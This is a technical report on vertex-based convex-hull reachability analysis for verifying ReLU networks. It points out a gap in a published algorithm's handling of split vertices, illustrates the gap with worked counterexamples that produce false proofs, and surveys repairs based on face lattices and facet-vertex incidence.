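# Convex-hull over-approximation of ReLU network output sets, and the cost of removing non-vertex points by linear programming

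## Reachable sets of ReLU networks and polytopes given by their vertices

A feedforward neural network f applies a sequence of layers to its input. Each layer multiplies a vector x by a weight matrix W, adds a bias vector b, and applies a nonlinear function to every coordinate. In many networks that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), so a layer computes ReLU(Wx + b). The last layer often omits the ReLU and outputs Wx + b.

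Verifying a ReLU network means proving that it behaves as intended on a whole region of inputs, not only on the inputs that were tested. Reachability analysis does this by computing, layer by layer, the set of outputs the region can produce. A ReLU layer usually turns a convex region into a non-convex one made of several pieces, and the number of pieces grows with every layer. One remedy is to replace the region after each layer with its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it, and to store that hull as a list of corner points. Zago, Camponogara and Antonelo (2023) built an algorithm on this idea in *Vertex-based reachability analysis for verifying ReLU deep neural networks*. The algorithm solves a small linear program for each listed point to determine whether the point is a true corner or can be removed.

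### The verification task

Given a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, the task is to prove that the network's output f(x) lies in Y for every x in X. For an image classifier, X might contain all pictures that differ from a given photograph by at most ε in each pixel, and Y all outputs in which the right label scores higher than every other label. Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, ask a narrower question about traffic signs. They let only selected pixels vary and check that the score for "Stop" stays above the score for a 60 km/h limit. For the ACAS Xu aircraft collision-avoidance networks, on which Zago and colleagues ran their tests, X is a box of distances, angles and speeds, and Y contains the outputs whose first score is at most 1500.

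In all these cases X has infinitely many points, so testing individual points cannot prove that the property holds. It holds exactly when the reachable set R = {f(x) : x in X} lies inside Y.

Computing R exactly often takes too much computation, so many methods compute an over-approximation, a larger set R̂ that contains R. If R̂ lies inside Y, so does R, and the property is proved. If R̂ extends outside Y, the property may or may not hold. Suppose a network has one output, the property is y ≤ 2, and a method returns the interval [0, 3]. The property holds if the true reachable set is [0, 1] and fails if it is [0, 2.5], but the method returns the same interval in both cases. The point y = 3 is not a counterexample in either case, because no input produces it.

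In their survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) describe this asymmetry using the standard terms "sound" and "complete". A method is sound if the property holds whenever the method returns "holds". It is complete if it never returns "unknown" and never returns "violated" for a property that holds, so a complete method that always finishes can prove every true property. Methods that over-approximate are sound but in general incomplete. The survey's shared code returns "violated" whenever the computed set is not contained in Y, even if that set is an over-approximation, in which case "violated" means only that the method failed to prove the property.

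### Polytopes and their two descriptions

A convex combination of points v₁, …, vₖ is a weighted average λ₁v₁ + … + λₖvₖ whose weights are all at least zero and add up to one. The convex combinations of two points form the segment between them, and those of three points not on a line form a triangle. The convex hull of a finite list of points is the set of all their convex combinations, and a polytope is any such set. The list is the polytope's V-representation (V for vertices).

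Every polytope also has an H-representation (H for half-spaces), which describes it as the set of solutions of finitely many linear inequalities, Cx ≤ d. Converting between the two representations can take a lot of computation, and the choice of which one to keep determines much of a reachability method's design.

A face of a polytope is the set of points where c·x reaches its maximum over the polytope, for some direction c. These are the last points a hyperplane perpendicular to c touches as it moves across the polytope in that direction. A face that consists of one point is a vertex, or corner, and a face that is a segment is an edge. Two vertices are adjacent if an edge joins them. A cube's faces include its eight vertices, twelve edges and six squares.

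A vertex is also a point that is not a convex combination of the other distinct points in the list. This definition matters more here because a list can contain interior points, points on an edge between its endpoints, and duplicates of a vertex. These are all non-vertex points, and deleting them while keeping one copy of each vertex does not change the hull.

### What a layer does to a polytope

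The affine half of a layer, x ↦ Wx + b, is easy. Take any point of the polytope and write it as a convex combination of the vertices. Since the weights add up to one, b = λ₁b + … + λₖb, and therefore

W(λ₁v₁ + … + λₖvₖ) + b = λ₁(Wv₁ + b) + … + λₖ(Wvₖ + b).

The equation shows that every point in the polytope maps into the hull of the mapped vertices. Reading it from right to left shows that every point of that hull is the image of a point in the polytope, so the image is exactly the hull. Some of the mapped vertices may no longer be vertices. For example, a corner of a cube can fall inside the outline of the cube's shadow.

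ReLU is linear within each orthant, though not across the whole space. An orthant is a region in which each coordinate keeps one sign. The plane has four, its quadrants, and n-dimensional space has 2ⁿ. Within an orthant, ReLU sets a fixed group of coordinates to zero and leaves the others as they are, which is the same as multiplying by a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones. Zago and colleagues base their correctness proofs on this fact. The argument for affine maps applies unchanged, so ReLU maps a polytope that lies within one orthant to the convex hull of its mapped vertices.

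This fails across orthants. The smallest example is the segment from (−1, 1) to (1, −1). ReLU sends its endpoints to (0, 1) and (1, 0), but it leaves the midpoint at the origin, which is not on the segment between those two points. The true image runs down the vertical axis from (0, 1) to the origin, then along the horizontal axis to (1, 0). The hull of the mapped endpoints is a slanted segment that misses every reachable point except its two ends, so any proof based on it is invalid. If one cuts the original segment at the origin first and maps all three points, their hull is a triangle that contains the whole image. Vertex methods therefore cut the polytope at zero before they apply ReLU.

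### Why store vertices

Two operations are trivial in the V-representation. Applying an affine map takes one matrix-vector product per listed point. The maximum of a linear function c·x over the polytope is its largest value on the listed points, because a weighted average cannot exceed the largest number being averaged. This makes the final check quick when linear inequalities define Y, because the output polytope lies inside Y exactly when every listed point does.

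For polytopes given by inequalities, by contrast, the affine map is the awkward step. At every layer, the survey's implementation of one inequality-based method converts each polytope to vertices, maps the vertices, and converts the result back to inequalities.

Intersection takes more computation in the V-representation than in the H-representation. To cut a polytope with a hyperplane in the H-representation, a program appends one row to the system. In the V-representation, it has to find the new vertices that the cut creates, which requires knowing which existing vertices are adjacent. A list of points does not record adjacency, so Zago and colleagues recover the edges by solving an optimisation problem for each pair of vertices.

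The list of vertices can also be very long. A box in n dimensions needs 2n inequalities but has 2ⁿ vertices. For the five inputs of ACAS Xu, that is 10 inequalities and a manageable 32 vertices. For a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, it is 1,568 inequalities and 2⁷⁸⁴ vertices, a number with 237 digits. By contrast, the set of points whose coordinates' absolute values sum to at most one has only 2n vertices but needs 2ⁿ inequalities. Most verification problems start from a box, though, so vertex methods are limited to networks with few inputs or to problems that let only a few inputs vary.

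### Linear programming

A linear program maximises or minimises a linear expression, such as 3u + 2v, subject to linear equations and inequalities. If the permitted values form a polytope, some vertex attains the optimum. The simplex method therefore moves from vertex to vertex along edges, while interior-point methods move through the interior. Both can also detect that no values satisfy the constraints. When the expression to optimise is a constant, the program only tests whether such values exist, which is called a feasibility test. A feasibility test can determine whether a point p lies in the hull of v₁, …, vₖ by checking for weights λ₁, …, λₖ that are nonnegative, add up to one, and satisfy λ₁v₁ + … + λₖvₖ = p.

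### From exact pieces to one hull per layer

*Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (Xiang, Tran and Johnson, 2017) computes R exactly. Its method, which the survey calls ExactReach, works with inequalities. It intersects the set with each orthant, where ReLU is linear, applies that linear map to each piece, and keeps the union of the results. (The published formula for pieces of mixed sign omits the last step of setting the non-positive coordinates to zero, although the derivation just before it includes that step. Liu and colleagues give the correct formula.) Because the computed set is exact, both "safe" and "unsafe" are reliable answers.

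The drawback is the number of polytopes. A layer with n neurons can split one polytope into as many as 2ⁿ, and the next layer can split each of those again. Xiang and colleagues tested a network with random weights, three inputs and seven hidden layers of seven neurons, for which the upper bound is 2⁴⁹, or about 560 trillion polytopes. Most sign patterns gave empty sets, and the count grew from 20 after the first layer to 1,250 at the end of the run, which took about twenty minutes on an ordinary computer. The worst case is thus a poor guide to any particular network, though the growth was still large for a network of only 49 hidden neurons.

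Merging the pieces after each layer stops that growth. The Ai2 method was built around this split-and-join pattern, originally with zonotopes, which are polytopes symmetric about a centre. The survey's own implementation also offers a version that cuts a general polytope along the orthants and takes the convex hull of the results. So the idea of taking one hull per layer already existed in January 2023. Zago and colleagues added algorithms that work with vertices from start to finish. APNM (Approximate Polytope Network Mapping) keeps one hull per layer, EPNM keeps the exact pieces separate, and PAPNM is a compromise that merges the pieces in groups.

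For the single hull, each layer goes as follows:

1. Apply the affine map: replace every listed point v by Wv + b. The hull of the results is the pre-activation polytope.
2. Cut at zero: add to the list the new corners that appear where the orthant boundaries slice through this polytope.
3. Apply ReLU to every point on the list.
4. Take the convex hull of everything on the list.
5. Delete the non-vertex points, with one feasibility test for each candidate.
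6. Hand the remaining points to the next layer and repeat. After the last affine map, compare the points with Y.

Step 4 requires no computation. It treats the list as one polytope instead of several pieces, which introduces the over-approximation. Step 5 can take a great deal of computation but does not change the set. A program that skipped it would have to carry the surplus points through the remaining layers, and would reach the same verdict if it finished.

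Zago and colleagues illustrate one layer with the square whose corners are (±1, ±1). Rounded to three decimals, the weight matrix has rows (0.493, −1.292) and (0.926, 0.675), and the bias is (−0.189, −0.148). The affine map turns the square into a tilted parallelogram that reaches into all four quadrants, and each of its four edges crosses an axis once. That makes eight points:

| Point | Before ReLU | After ReLU | Outcome |
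|---|---|---|---|
| image of (1, 1) | (−0.988, 1.453) | (0, 1.453) | stays |
| image of (−1, 1) | (−1.974, −0.399) | (0, 0) | stays |
| image of (−1, −1) | (0.611, −1.749) | (0.611, 0) | goes: lies on an edge |
| image of (1, −1) | (1.596, 0.102) | (1.596, 0.102) | stays |
| crossing | (−1.761, 0) | (0, 0) | goes: copy of the origin |
| crossing | (0, 0.936) | (0, 0.936) | goes: lies on an edge |
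| crossing | (0, −1.430) | (0, 0) | goes: copy of the origin |
| crossing | (1.542, 0) | (1.542, 0) | stays |

The origin lies inside the parallelogram, so it is also a corner of all four pieces. Omitting it from the list does no harm here only because other points happen to map to it.

The exact image is a quadrilateral with corners (0, 0), (1.542, 0), (1.596, 0.102) and (0, 0.936), plus a spike along the vertical axis up to (0, 1.453). The hull also includes the triangle between the spike and the quadrilateral. That triangle contains points that no input in the square can produce, such as (0.4, 1.0). The analysis of the next layer starts from the four points that remain, so it treats (0.4, 1.0) as reachable.

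## Cutting the polytope at zero before applying ReLU

In the parallelogram example, the hull contains every output of the layer because it was built from enough points. A hull built from too few points can miss outputs, as happened with the segment from (−1, 1) to (1, −1) when only its endpoints went through ReLU. A network with one input x between −1 and 1 and two hidden values, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), produces that segment before ReLU is applied. The hidden values add up to |x|. Both mapped endpoints, (0, 1) and (1, 0), have coordinates that add up to 1, so a program that maps only the endpoints would report a proof that the sum never falls below 1, although the sum is 0 at x = 0.

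The list of points needs a guarantee that its convex hull contains the whole output set, because a hull that is too small can lead to a proof of a false property, whereas one that is too large can at worst leave a true property unproved.

### When the hull contains every output

Let P be the pre-activation polytope, with one coordinate for each of the layer's n neurons. The intersection of P with each closed orthant is a cell, which is also a polytope. The split vertices are the vertices of all the cells.

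**Theorem.** If a finite list L of points of P contains every split vertex, then the hull of ReLU(L) equals the hull of ReLU(P).

For the proof, take any x in P. It lies in some orthant, hence in a cell, and is a convex combination of that cell's vertices s₁, …, sₖ with weights λ₁, …, λₖ. On the whole orthant ReLU acts as one diagonal matrix D, so

ReLU(x) = Dx = λ₁Ds₁ + … + λₖDsₖ = λ₁ReLU(s₁) + … + λₖReLU(sₖ).

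All the sᵢ are on the list, so ReLU(x) lies in the hull of the mapped list. This inclusion is enough for soundness. Conversely, every point of L belongs to P, so every mapped point is the layer's output for some point of P. The hull of the mapped list is therefore contained in the hull of the exact image.

The convex hull of the exact image is the smallest convex over-approximation of the layer's output for a given input polytope, because any convex set that contains the image also contains its hull. From the second layer on, the input polytope may include points that no network input produces, so the final hull may not be the smallest convex over-approximation of the network's output set.

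If the polytope entering a layer contains every value that can reach that layer, and the list is complete, then the hull leaving the layer contains every value that can leave it. Zago and colleagues use this step to prove that APNM is sound, by induction over the layers. The proof fails if the list is incomplete at any layer.

The condition in the theorem is sufficient but not necessary. A split vertex can be left off the list without changing the hull if its image lies in the hull of the other images. This was true of the origin in the parallelogram example, and it is always true of the origin in the plane. If the origin lies inside a polygon, the negative half of the horizontal axis leaves the polygon at some point (−a, 0). That point is a vertex or an edge crossing, so it is on the list, and ReLU maps it to the origin.

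### Finding the edges

To find where the orthant boundaries cut the polytope, Zago and colleagues first determine which pairs of vertices are adjacent. By their rule, two vertices vᵢ and vⱼ are adjacent exactly when every convex combination of the vertices that equals their midpoint gives positive weight to both vᵢ and vⱼ.

A mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers, checks whether vᵢ and vⱼ are adjacent. Its variables are the weights λ, which must produce the midpoint of vᵢ and vⱼ, and η, which is either 0 or 1. The constraints λᵢ ≤ η and λⱼ ≤ 1 − η force the weight of vᵢ to zero when η = 0 and the weight of vⱼ to zero when η = 1. If the program has a solution, the pair is not adjacent.

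The parallelogram has six pairs of vertices. The two pairs of opposite vertices share a midpoint, so the program has a solution for each of them and neither diagonal is an edge. The program has no solution for the other four pairs, which are the sides.

The rule is correct when the list contains each vertex once and nothing else. Suppose vᵢ and vⱼ are adjacent. Then some linear function reaches its maximum over the polytope only on the edge between them. A weighted average of listed points reaches that maximum only if every point with positive weight does, and vᵢ and vⱼ are the only listed points that do. Writing the midpoint as such an average therefore requires weight ½ on each, so neither can be left out.

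Now suppose vᵢ and vⱼ are not adjacent. The smallest face containing their midpoint then has other vertices, and some combination yields the midpoint with positive weight on every vertex of that face. If we move the weights in a straight line from the half-and-half combination through this one and beyond, the weights of the other vertices only grow. The sum of the weights of vᵢ and vⱼ therefore shrinks, so eventually one of them reaches zero while the other is still nonnegative, which gives a combination that leaves out one of the pair.

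By the same reasoning, the integer variable is unnecessary. An ordinary linear program can maximise the total weight on the vertices other than vᵢ and vⱼ, over all convex combinations that equal their midpoint. The pair is adjacent exactly when that maximum is zero.

Duplicate points, however, can make the edge test fail. The printed algorithms delete non-vertex points after ReLU but not between the next affine map and the edge test, and an affine map can send two vertices to the same point. The following example is an original check of the printed steps, not a published result. Let the inputs be the square [−1, 1]² and the hidden values ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(−x₁), so the second input has no effect. Before ReLU, the affine map sends two corners to (1, −1) and two to (−1, 1). The midpoint of any two distinct points is the origin, and the duplicates still give it as a convex combination when one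 member of the pair is left out. The test therefore finds no edges, so the program computes no crossings, and APNM returns the same unsound segment, from (0, 1) to (1, 0), as a program that maps only the endpoints.

A surplus point in the middle of an edge has the same effect, because the test then rejects the edge and both of its halves. Such coincidences are rare with typical weights, but weights of exactly zero, as in a pruned network, can produce them. Also deleting non-vertex points after the affine map fixes this.

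### Finding the crossings

Suppose an edge joins v and w, and their k-th coordinates have opposite signs. The point where the edge meets the boundary of coordinate k is

p = v + λ(w − v), with λ = −vₖ / (wₖ − vₖ).

Setting the k-th coordinate of the moving point to zero gives the formula. In the example, one edge runs from (−0.988, 1.453) to (1.596, 0.102). The first coordinate changes sign along this edge, so the edge crosses zero at λ = 0.988 / 2.585 ≈ 0.382, which is the point (0, 0.936).

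Zago and colleagues detect sign changes along an edge by representing the sign of each endpoint coordinate as 1, 0 or −1 and subtracting one endpoint's values from the other's. A difference of 2 or −2 means that the edge crosses the boundary. A difference of 1 or −1 means that one endpoint already lies on it, so no new point is needed. An edge that changes sign in several coordinates gets one crossing point for each. In floating-point arithmetic, setting pₖ to exactly zero is safer than using the formula's rounded result, because EPNM later sorts the points by sign.

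The parallelogram has four vertices and four crossings, and the origin lies inside it, which makes nine split vertices. Each of the four cells is a quadrilateral with one original vertex, two crossings and the origin as its corners. ReLU does something different to each cell:

- The cell in the upper right quadrant stays as it is.
- The upper left cell flattens onto the vertical axis, from the origin up to (0, 1.453). This is the spike in the exact image.
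- The lower right cell flattens onto the horizontal axis between the origin and (1.542, 0), with its original vertex landing between them at (0.611, 0).
- The lower left cell collapses to the origin.

APNM does not check for the origin and does not need to here, but EPNM must because it keeps the cells separate. Without the origin, the upper right cell would lose the triangle with vertices (0, 0), (1.542, 0) and (0, 0.936), which is about 87% of the cell's area. EPNM therefore runs a feasibility test to check whether the origin belongs to the pre-activation polytope, and adds it if so. It then sorts the points into orthants, placing each point with a zero coordinate in every orthant that the point touches.

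### Corners that lie on no edge

Zago and colleagues claim that these points are always enough. They first show, correctly, that when a single half-space cuts a polytope, the vertices of the remaining part are the old vertices in the half-space and the points where the old edges meet its boundary. Since an orthant is an intersection of n half-spaces, they conclude "by induction" that the vertices of a cell are the vertices of P in the orthant, the points where the edges of P meet the orthant's boundaries, and the origin if P contains it.

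The induction has a gap. After the first cut, the remaining polytope has edges that P did not have, because the cutting hyperplane creates a new edge in each two-dimensional face of P that it cuts through. The second cut can cross one of these new edges, and the crossing point is then a vertex of the cell that does not lie on any edge of P.

Let s be a point of P, and let F be the smallest face of P that contains it. Then s is a split vertex if and only if every nonzero direction within F changes at least one of the coordinates that are zero at s. If some direction changed none of them, s could move a little both ways along it without leaving F or the cell, so s would be the middle of a segment in the cell and not a vertex. Conversely, suppose s is the middle of a segment inside a cell. The segment lies in F, because a face that contains the middle of a segment in P contains the whole segment.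 The coordinates that are zero at s stay zero along the segment, because no coordinate changes sign within a cell.

A split vertex in the interior of a d-dimensional face must have at least d coordinates equal to zero, because the face has d independent directions. The minimum is therefore zero for an original vertex, one for an edge crossing, and two for a corner inside a two-dimensional face. In the plane, the only point with two zero coordinates is the origin, so split vertices can only be original vertices, edge crossings or the origin. With three or more neurons, a corner inside a two-dimensional face can have two zero coordinates and a nonzero third, which makes it neither an edge crossing nor the origin.

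The cube [−1, 1]³ shows how many points are lost. Its split vertices are all the points whose coordinates are −1, 0 or 1, of which there are 27: eight corners, twelve edge midpoints, six face centres and the centre. The edge crossings and the origin, added to the corners, give 21. The six face centres are missing. The shortfall grows quickly with the dimension:

| Cube [−1, 1]ⁿ | Split vertices (3ⁿ) | Corners, edge crossings and origin | Missing |
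|---|---|---|---|
| n = 2 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| n = 3 | 27 | 21 | 6 |
| n = 5 | 243 | 113 | 130 |
| n = 10 | 59,049 | 6,145 | 52,904 |

For this cube, APNM still gives the exact image, [0, 1]³, because the cube's eight corners alone map to the eight corners of [0, 1]³. EPNM gives a smaller set. For the positive orthant, it keeps the origin, (1, 1, 1) and the three edge midpoints, such as (0, 1, 1), and the hull of those five points has half the volume of [0, 1]³. The other seven cells map to flat pieces on the surface of [0, 1]³. EPNM's supposedly exact set therefore omits (0.9, 0.1, 0.1), even though ReLU leaves that point of the cube unchanged.

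### Two false proofs

The two networks below are again this report's own examples, used to check the algorithms by hand as printed. Both take inputs from the square [−1, 1]² and have three hidden neurons.

The first affects only APNM. Let the hidden values be ReLU(x₁), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), and let the output be their sum. The pre-activation polytope is a parallelogram through the origin, with corners (1, 1, −2), (1, −1, 0), (−1, 1, 0) and (−1, −1, 2). Its edge crossings are (1, 0, −1), (0, 1, −1), (−1, 0, 1) and (0, −1, 1). After ReLU, the coordinates of each of these eight points sum to 1 or 2. APNM would therefore give a lower bound of 1 on the output, but the output at the input (0, 0) is 0. The origin check in EPNM catches this case.

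Moving the polytope away from the origin defeats that check too. Let the hidden values be

h₁ = ReLU(x₁), h₂ = ReLU(x₂), h₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 10),

and the output y = h₃ − 2h₁ − 2h₂. The third pre-activation stays between 8 and 12, so its ReLU changes nothing. Since x − 2·max(0, x) = −|x|, the output is

y = 10 − |x₁| − |x₂|.

Its maximum is 10, at the input (0, 0). The printed steps collect these points:

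| Inputs | Before ReLU | After ReLU | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1, 12) | (1, 1, 12) | 8 |
| (1, −1) | (1, −1, 10) | (1, 0, 10) | 8 |
| (−1, 1) | (−1, 1, 10) | (0, 1, 10) | 8 |
| (−1, −1) | (−1, −1, 8) | (0, 0, 8) | 8 |
| (0, 1), crossing | (0, 1, 11) | (0, 1, 11) | 9 |
| (0, −1), crossing | (0, −1, 9) | (0, 0, 9) | 9 |
| (1, 0), crossing | (1, 0, 11) | (1, 0, 11) | 9 |
| (−1, 0), crossing | (−1, 0, 9) | (0, 0, 9) | 9 |

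The list is missing the split vertex (0, 0, 10), which lies in the middle of the parallelogram, where the first two coordinates are both zero. The largest output on the list is 9, so the method would give a false proof that y never exceeds 9.5. In fact, y exceeds 9.5 wherever |x₁| + |x₂| < 0.5, which is one eighth of the input square.

EPNM gives the same wrong result. The origin is not in the polytope, so the check for it adds no point, and each of the four cells becomes a triangle instead of a parallelogram. The union of the triangles omits the images of all inputs with |x₁| + |x₂| < 1, which is half of the square. PAPNM collects its points the same way before merging the cells, and its output also stops at 9.

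No one appears to have corrected the algorithms. The preprint by Zago and colleagues has only one version, dated 27 January 2023, and web searches found no erratum or later journal version. Its reference list includes a Julia program by the three authors but gives no address for it, and the searches found no public copy. The program may differ from the printed steps.

The gap matters for the paper's experiments. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and fifty neurons in each hidden layer, so the first pre-activation polytope has at most five dimensions in a fifty-dimensional space. It contains the origin only if a single input point makes all fifty pre-activations zero, which almost never happens with trained weights. Corners where two to five pre-activations are zero at once are much more likely, and the steps as printed miss the ones that lie inside higher-dimensional faces.

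Zago and colleagues report that EPNM proved y₀ ≤ 1500, where y₀ is the first output score, for 43 of the 45 networks. If their program follows the printed algorithm, these results are not proofs. The conclusions may still be correct, since in the published results they quote for Reluplex, a search-based verifier, the property held for 41 of the networks and was violated for none.

Testing random inputs can reveal such a fault. In the second network, half of all inputs give an output above the computed maximum of 9, so a few random inputs would almost certainly expose the error. The test is weaker in higher dimensions, where the inputs that reveal the fault can be a tiny part of the input set. Passing the test doesn't prove that the fault is absent.

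### Cutting one coordinate at a time

The statement about a single half-space is correct, so the induction works if each cut uses the edges of the current pieces rather than those of P. To repair the method, a program can process one neuron at a time, splitting every piece that has vertices on both sides of zero for that neuron and updating the edges of the two parts before moving to the next.

In the second network, the cut at x₁ = 0 creates the points (0, 1, 11) and (0, −1, 9) and an edge between them. The second coordinate changes sign along this edge, so the cut at x₂ = 0 adds the point (0, 0, 10), whose output is 10.

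The simplest way to update the edges is to repeat the midpoint test on each new piece, but this adds many optimisation problems to a step that already has one for every pair of vertices. Deriving the new edges from the old structure takes less computation, and almost none in two dimensions. *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation* (2019) stores each polygon as a list of vertices in counter-clockwise order, so that neighbours in the list are adjacent, and splits it at one orthant boundary at a time until every piece lies in a single orthant. The splitting routine in *SyReNN* (2021) uses the same crossing formula but places the new points in the input space. It returns two lists of vertices, both of which include the two new points, and the new edge is the side between those points. This is sufficient for a network with two inputs, like the counterexamples above.

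*Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (Yang, Tran and colleagues, 2020) handles higher dimensions by storing the whole face lattice, a record of all faces and of which faces contain which. The faces of a tetrahedron, for example, are its four vertices, six edges and four triangles, and the solid itself. To cut at a hyperplane, the method checks which side each vertex is on. If vertices lie strictly on both sides, every face that the hyperplane cuts through yields a new face one dimension lower, so an edge yields a vertex and a triangle yields an edge. If one old face contains another and the hyperplane cuts both, the new face from the larger contains the new face from the smaller. The method can therefore find the new edges from the old faces without optimisation.

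*Reachability Analysis of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) divides the operation into four steps:

1. Find the faces of each dimension that the hyperplane meets, from the lowest dimension up.
2. Build the lattice of the new faces.
3. Divide the old lattice into two parts according to the signs of the vertices.
4. Attach the new faces to both parts.

The face-lattice method of Yang and colleagues cuts the network's input set rather than the mapped polytope. For each piece, it stores the part of the input set that the piece came from and the affine map from that part to the current layer. For each neuron, it computes the hyperplane in the input space where the neuron's pre-activation is zero, and cuts the stored part along it. Because the stored structure is that of the input set, it stays valid even if the affine map sends two vertices to the same point.

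A method with one hull per layer cannot go back to the network's input in this way, because the hull contains points that no input produces, but it can go back one layer. The program cuts the polytope entering the layer at each hyperplane wₖ·x + bₖ = 0, where wₖ is the k-th row of the weight matrix and bₖ is the k-th bias, before applying the affine map and ReLU. The theorem's proof still works because the affine map followed by ReLU is affine on each piece. This order also avoids the fault in the edge test, because the list entering the layer contains no duplicates if the previous deletion step was done properly.

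Berzins (2023), in *Polyhedral Complex Extraction from ReLU Networks using Edge Subdivision*, considers it computationally redundant to split whole regions and proposes subdividing only their edges. The method uses sign vectors to encode how the pieces fit together, and it takes seconds for millions of cells on a consumer graphics card.

### Tracking facets and vertices

The cuts require only the polytope's facets, which are the faces one dimension below the polytope, and the vertices on each facet, rather than the full face lattice. The exact method in *Reachability analysis of deep ReLU neural networks using facet-vertex incidence* (Yang, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) is based on this information. *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2021) describes the data structure, a matrix with one row for each facet and one column for each vertex. An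 entry is 1 if the facet contains the vertex and 0 otherwise. For a three-dimensional cube, the matrix has six rows and eight columns, with four ones in each row.

An affine map changes the coordinates of the vertices but leaves the matrix unchanged, as long as the map does not flatten the polytope. When a cube is projected onto a plane, for example, some corners may no longer be vertices, so the matrix no longer describes the mapped set. Cutting before the affine map avoids that problem here too.

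The matrix also makes the midpoint test unnecessary. Two vertices are adjacent exactly when no third vertex lies on every facet that contains both, because the intersection of those facets is the smallest face containing the two vertices. A program can check this by comparing columns of zeros and ones.

The cut gives both parts a new facet, which lies on the hyperplane. A new vertex on the edge between v and w lies on this facet and on every facet that contains both v and w. Vertices that were already on the hyperplane also belong to the new facet. Each part drops the facets that lie wholly on the other side.

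In the earlier example of the cube [−1, 1]³, the cut at x₁ = 0 creates the vertices (0, 1, 1) and (0, −1, 1). Both lie on the new facet x₁ = 0 and the old facet x₃ = 1, and no other vertex lies on both facets, so they are adjacent. The cut at x₂ = 0 crosses the edge between them and creates (0, 0, 1), one of the six face centres that the printed algorithms miss. It creates (0, 0, −1) in the same way. The cut at x₃ = 0 creates the other four face centres and completes the list of 27 points.

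## How much the hull adds, and when that changes the verdict

When the list of points is complete, the hull contains every output of the layer and usually some points that no input produces. Whether those extra points prevent a proof depends on the shape of the safe set Y and on how later layers transform them.

### The excess in the parallelogram example

In the example by Zago and colleagues, the exact image consists of a quadrilateral with area 0.826 and the spike on the vertical axis, which has no area. The hull has area 1.238, about 50% more, because it adds a triangle with corners (0, 0.936), (0, 1.453) and (1.596, 0.102).

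No input maps to a point inside this triangle. ReLU leaves positive coordinates unchanged, so an output with two positive coordinates must be a point of the parallelogram. The lower side of the triangle runs along the parallelogram's edge from (−0.988, 1.453) to (1.596, 0.102), and the whole parallelogram lies on or below that edge. Inputs do map to the triangle's side on the vertical axis, which is the upper part of the spike.

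The 50% figure is specific to these weights. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, use a parallelogram whose exact image is the triangle (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) plus the line segments from (1, 0) to (2, 0) and from (0, 1) to (0, 2), so the hull has four times the area of the exact image. For the input segment from (−1, 1) to (1, −1), the exact image is two line segments with zero area, while the hull has area 0.5.

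The area the hull adds is also a poor guide to whether the verdict changes. A linear function has the same maximum on a set as on its hull. In the parallelogram example, the maximum sum of the two coordinates is 1.699 on both, so the extra triangle does not change the verdict if the property is an upper limit on that sum.

### Convex and non-convex safe sets

Likewise, a hull taken only at the output never changes the verdict for any convex safe set Y. The hull is the smallest convex set that contains the exact output set R, so it lies in Y exactly when R does.

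The ACAS Xu property y₀ ≤ 1500 has a convex safe set because that set is a half-space. The requirement that the right label score at least as high as every other label also has a convex safe set, since it consists of linear inequalities that must all hold.

"y₀ is not the smallest output" is different. It requires y₀ > y₁ or y₀ > y₂ or one of the other comparisons, and a union of half-spaces is usually not convex. Take a network with one input x in [−1, 1] and the outputs

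y₀ = 1, y₁ = 4·ReLU(x), y₂ = 4·ReLU(−x).

The output (y₀, y₁, y₂) moves from (1, 0, 4) to (1, 0, 0) and then to (1, 4, 0). At least one of y₁ and y₂ is always 0, so y₀ is never the smallest. But we can't prove this from the hull of these points, because it contains (1, 2, 2), where y₀ is the smallest.

A non-convex safe set Y also invalidates the quick final check of whether every listed point lies in Y. Suppose the outputs are 1, 2 + 2x and 2 − 2x, and the reachable set is the segment from (1, 0, 4) to (1, 4, 0). Both endpoints are safe, but x = 0 gives (1, 2, 2), which is unsafe. A program that checked only the endpoints would report a false proof, so the program must instead search the whole hull for a violation. Because the unsafe set here is convex, one linear program can do this by searching for weights λ whose convex combination of the listed points satisfies y₀ ≤ y₁ and y₀ ≤ y₂.

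### Excess that passes through a second layer

The argument for convex safe sets covers only a hull taken at the output. A hull taken at a hidden layer can spoil a proof even if Y is a half-space. Consider a network with one input s in [−1, 1] and two hidden layers:

h₁ = ReLU(s), h₂ = ReLU(−s),

k₁ = ReLU(h₁), k₂ = ReLU(h₁ − h₂),

with output y = k₁ − k₂. If s is positive, then h = (s, 0) and k = (s, s), so y = 0. If s is negative, then h = (0, −s) and k = (0, 0), so again y = 0. The output is 0 for every input.

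Before ReLU, the first layer gives the familiar segment from (−1, 1) to (1, −1), so the hull after ReLU is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). In the second layer, the edge between (1, 0) and (0, 1) crosses the boundary where h₁ − h₂ = 0, which adds a fourth point:

| Point h | Before the second ReLU | After it (k) | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 |
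| (0, 1) | (0, −1) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5), crossing | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 |

The property y ≤ 0.25 is true, but the computed range of [0, 0.5] is too wide to prove it. The cause is the fourth point, where h₁ and h₂ both equal 0.5. This is impossible because s would have to equal both 0.5 and −0.5.

For nonnegative h₁ and h₂, the second layer and the output together compute min(h₁, h₂). The hidden values that give y ≤ 0.25 are therefore those with h₁ ≤ 0.25 or h₂ ≤ 0.25, which form a non-convex set. This is the safe set to compare with the hull at the first layer. Later ReLU layers can make it non-convex even when the property on the final output is a single inequality.

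Weights in later layers can enlarge the error without limit. Multiplying the output weights by 1,000, for example, makes the computed range [0, 500], although the true output is still always 0.

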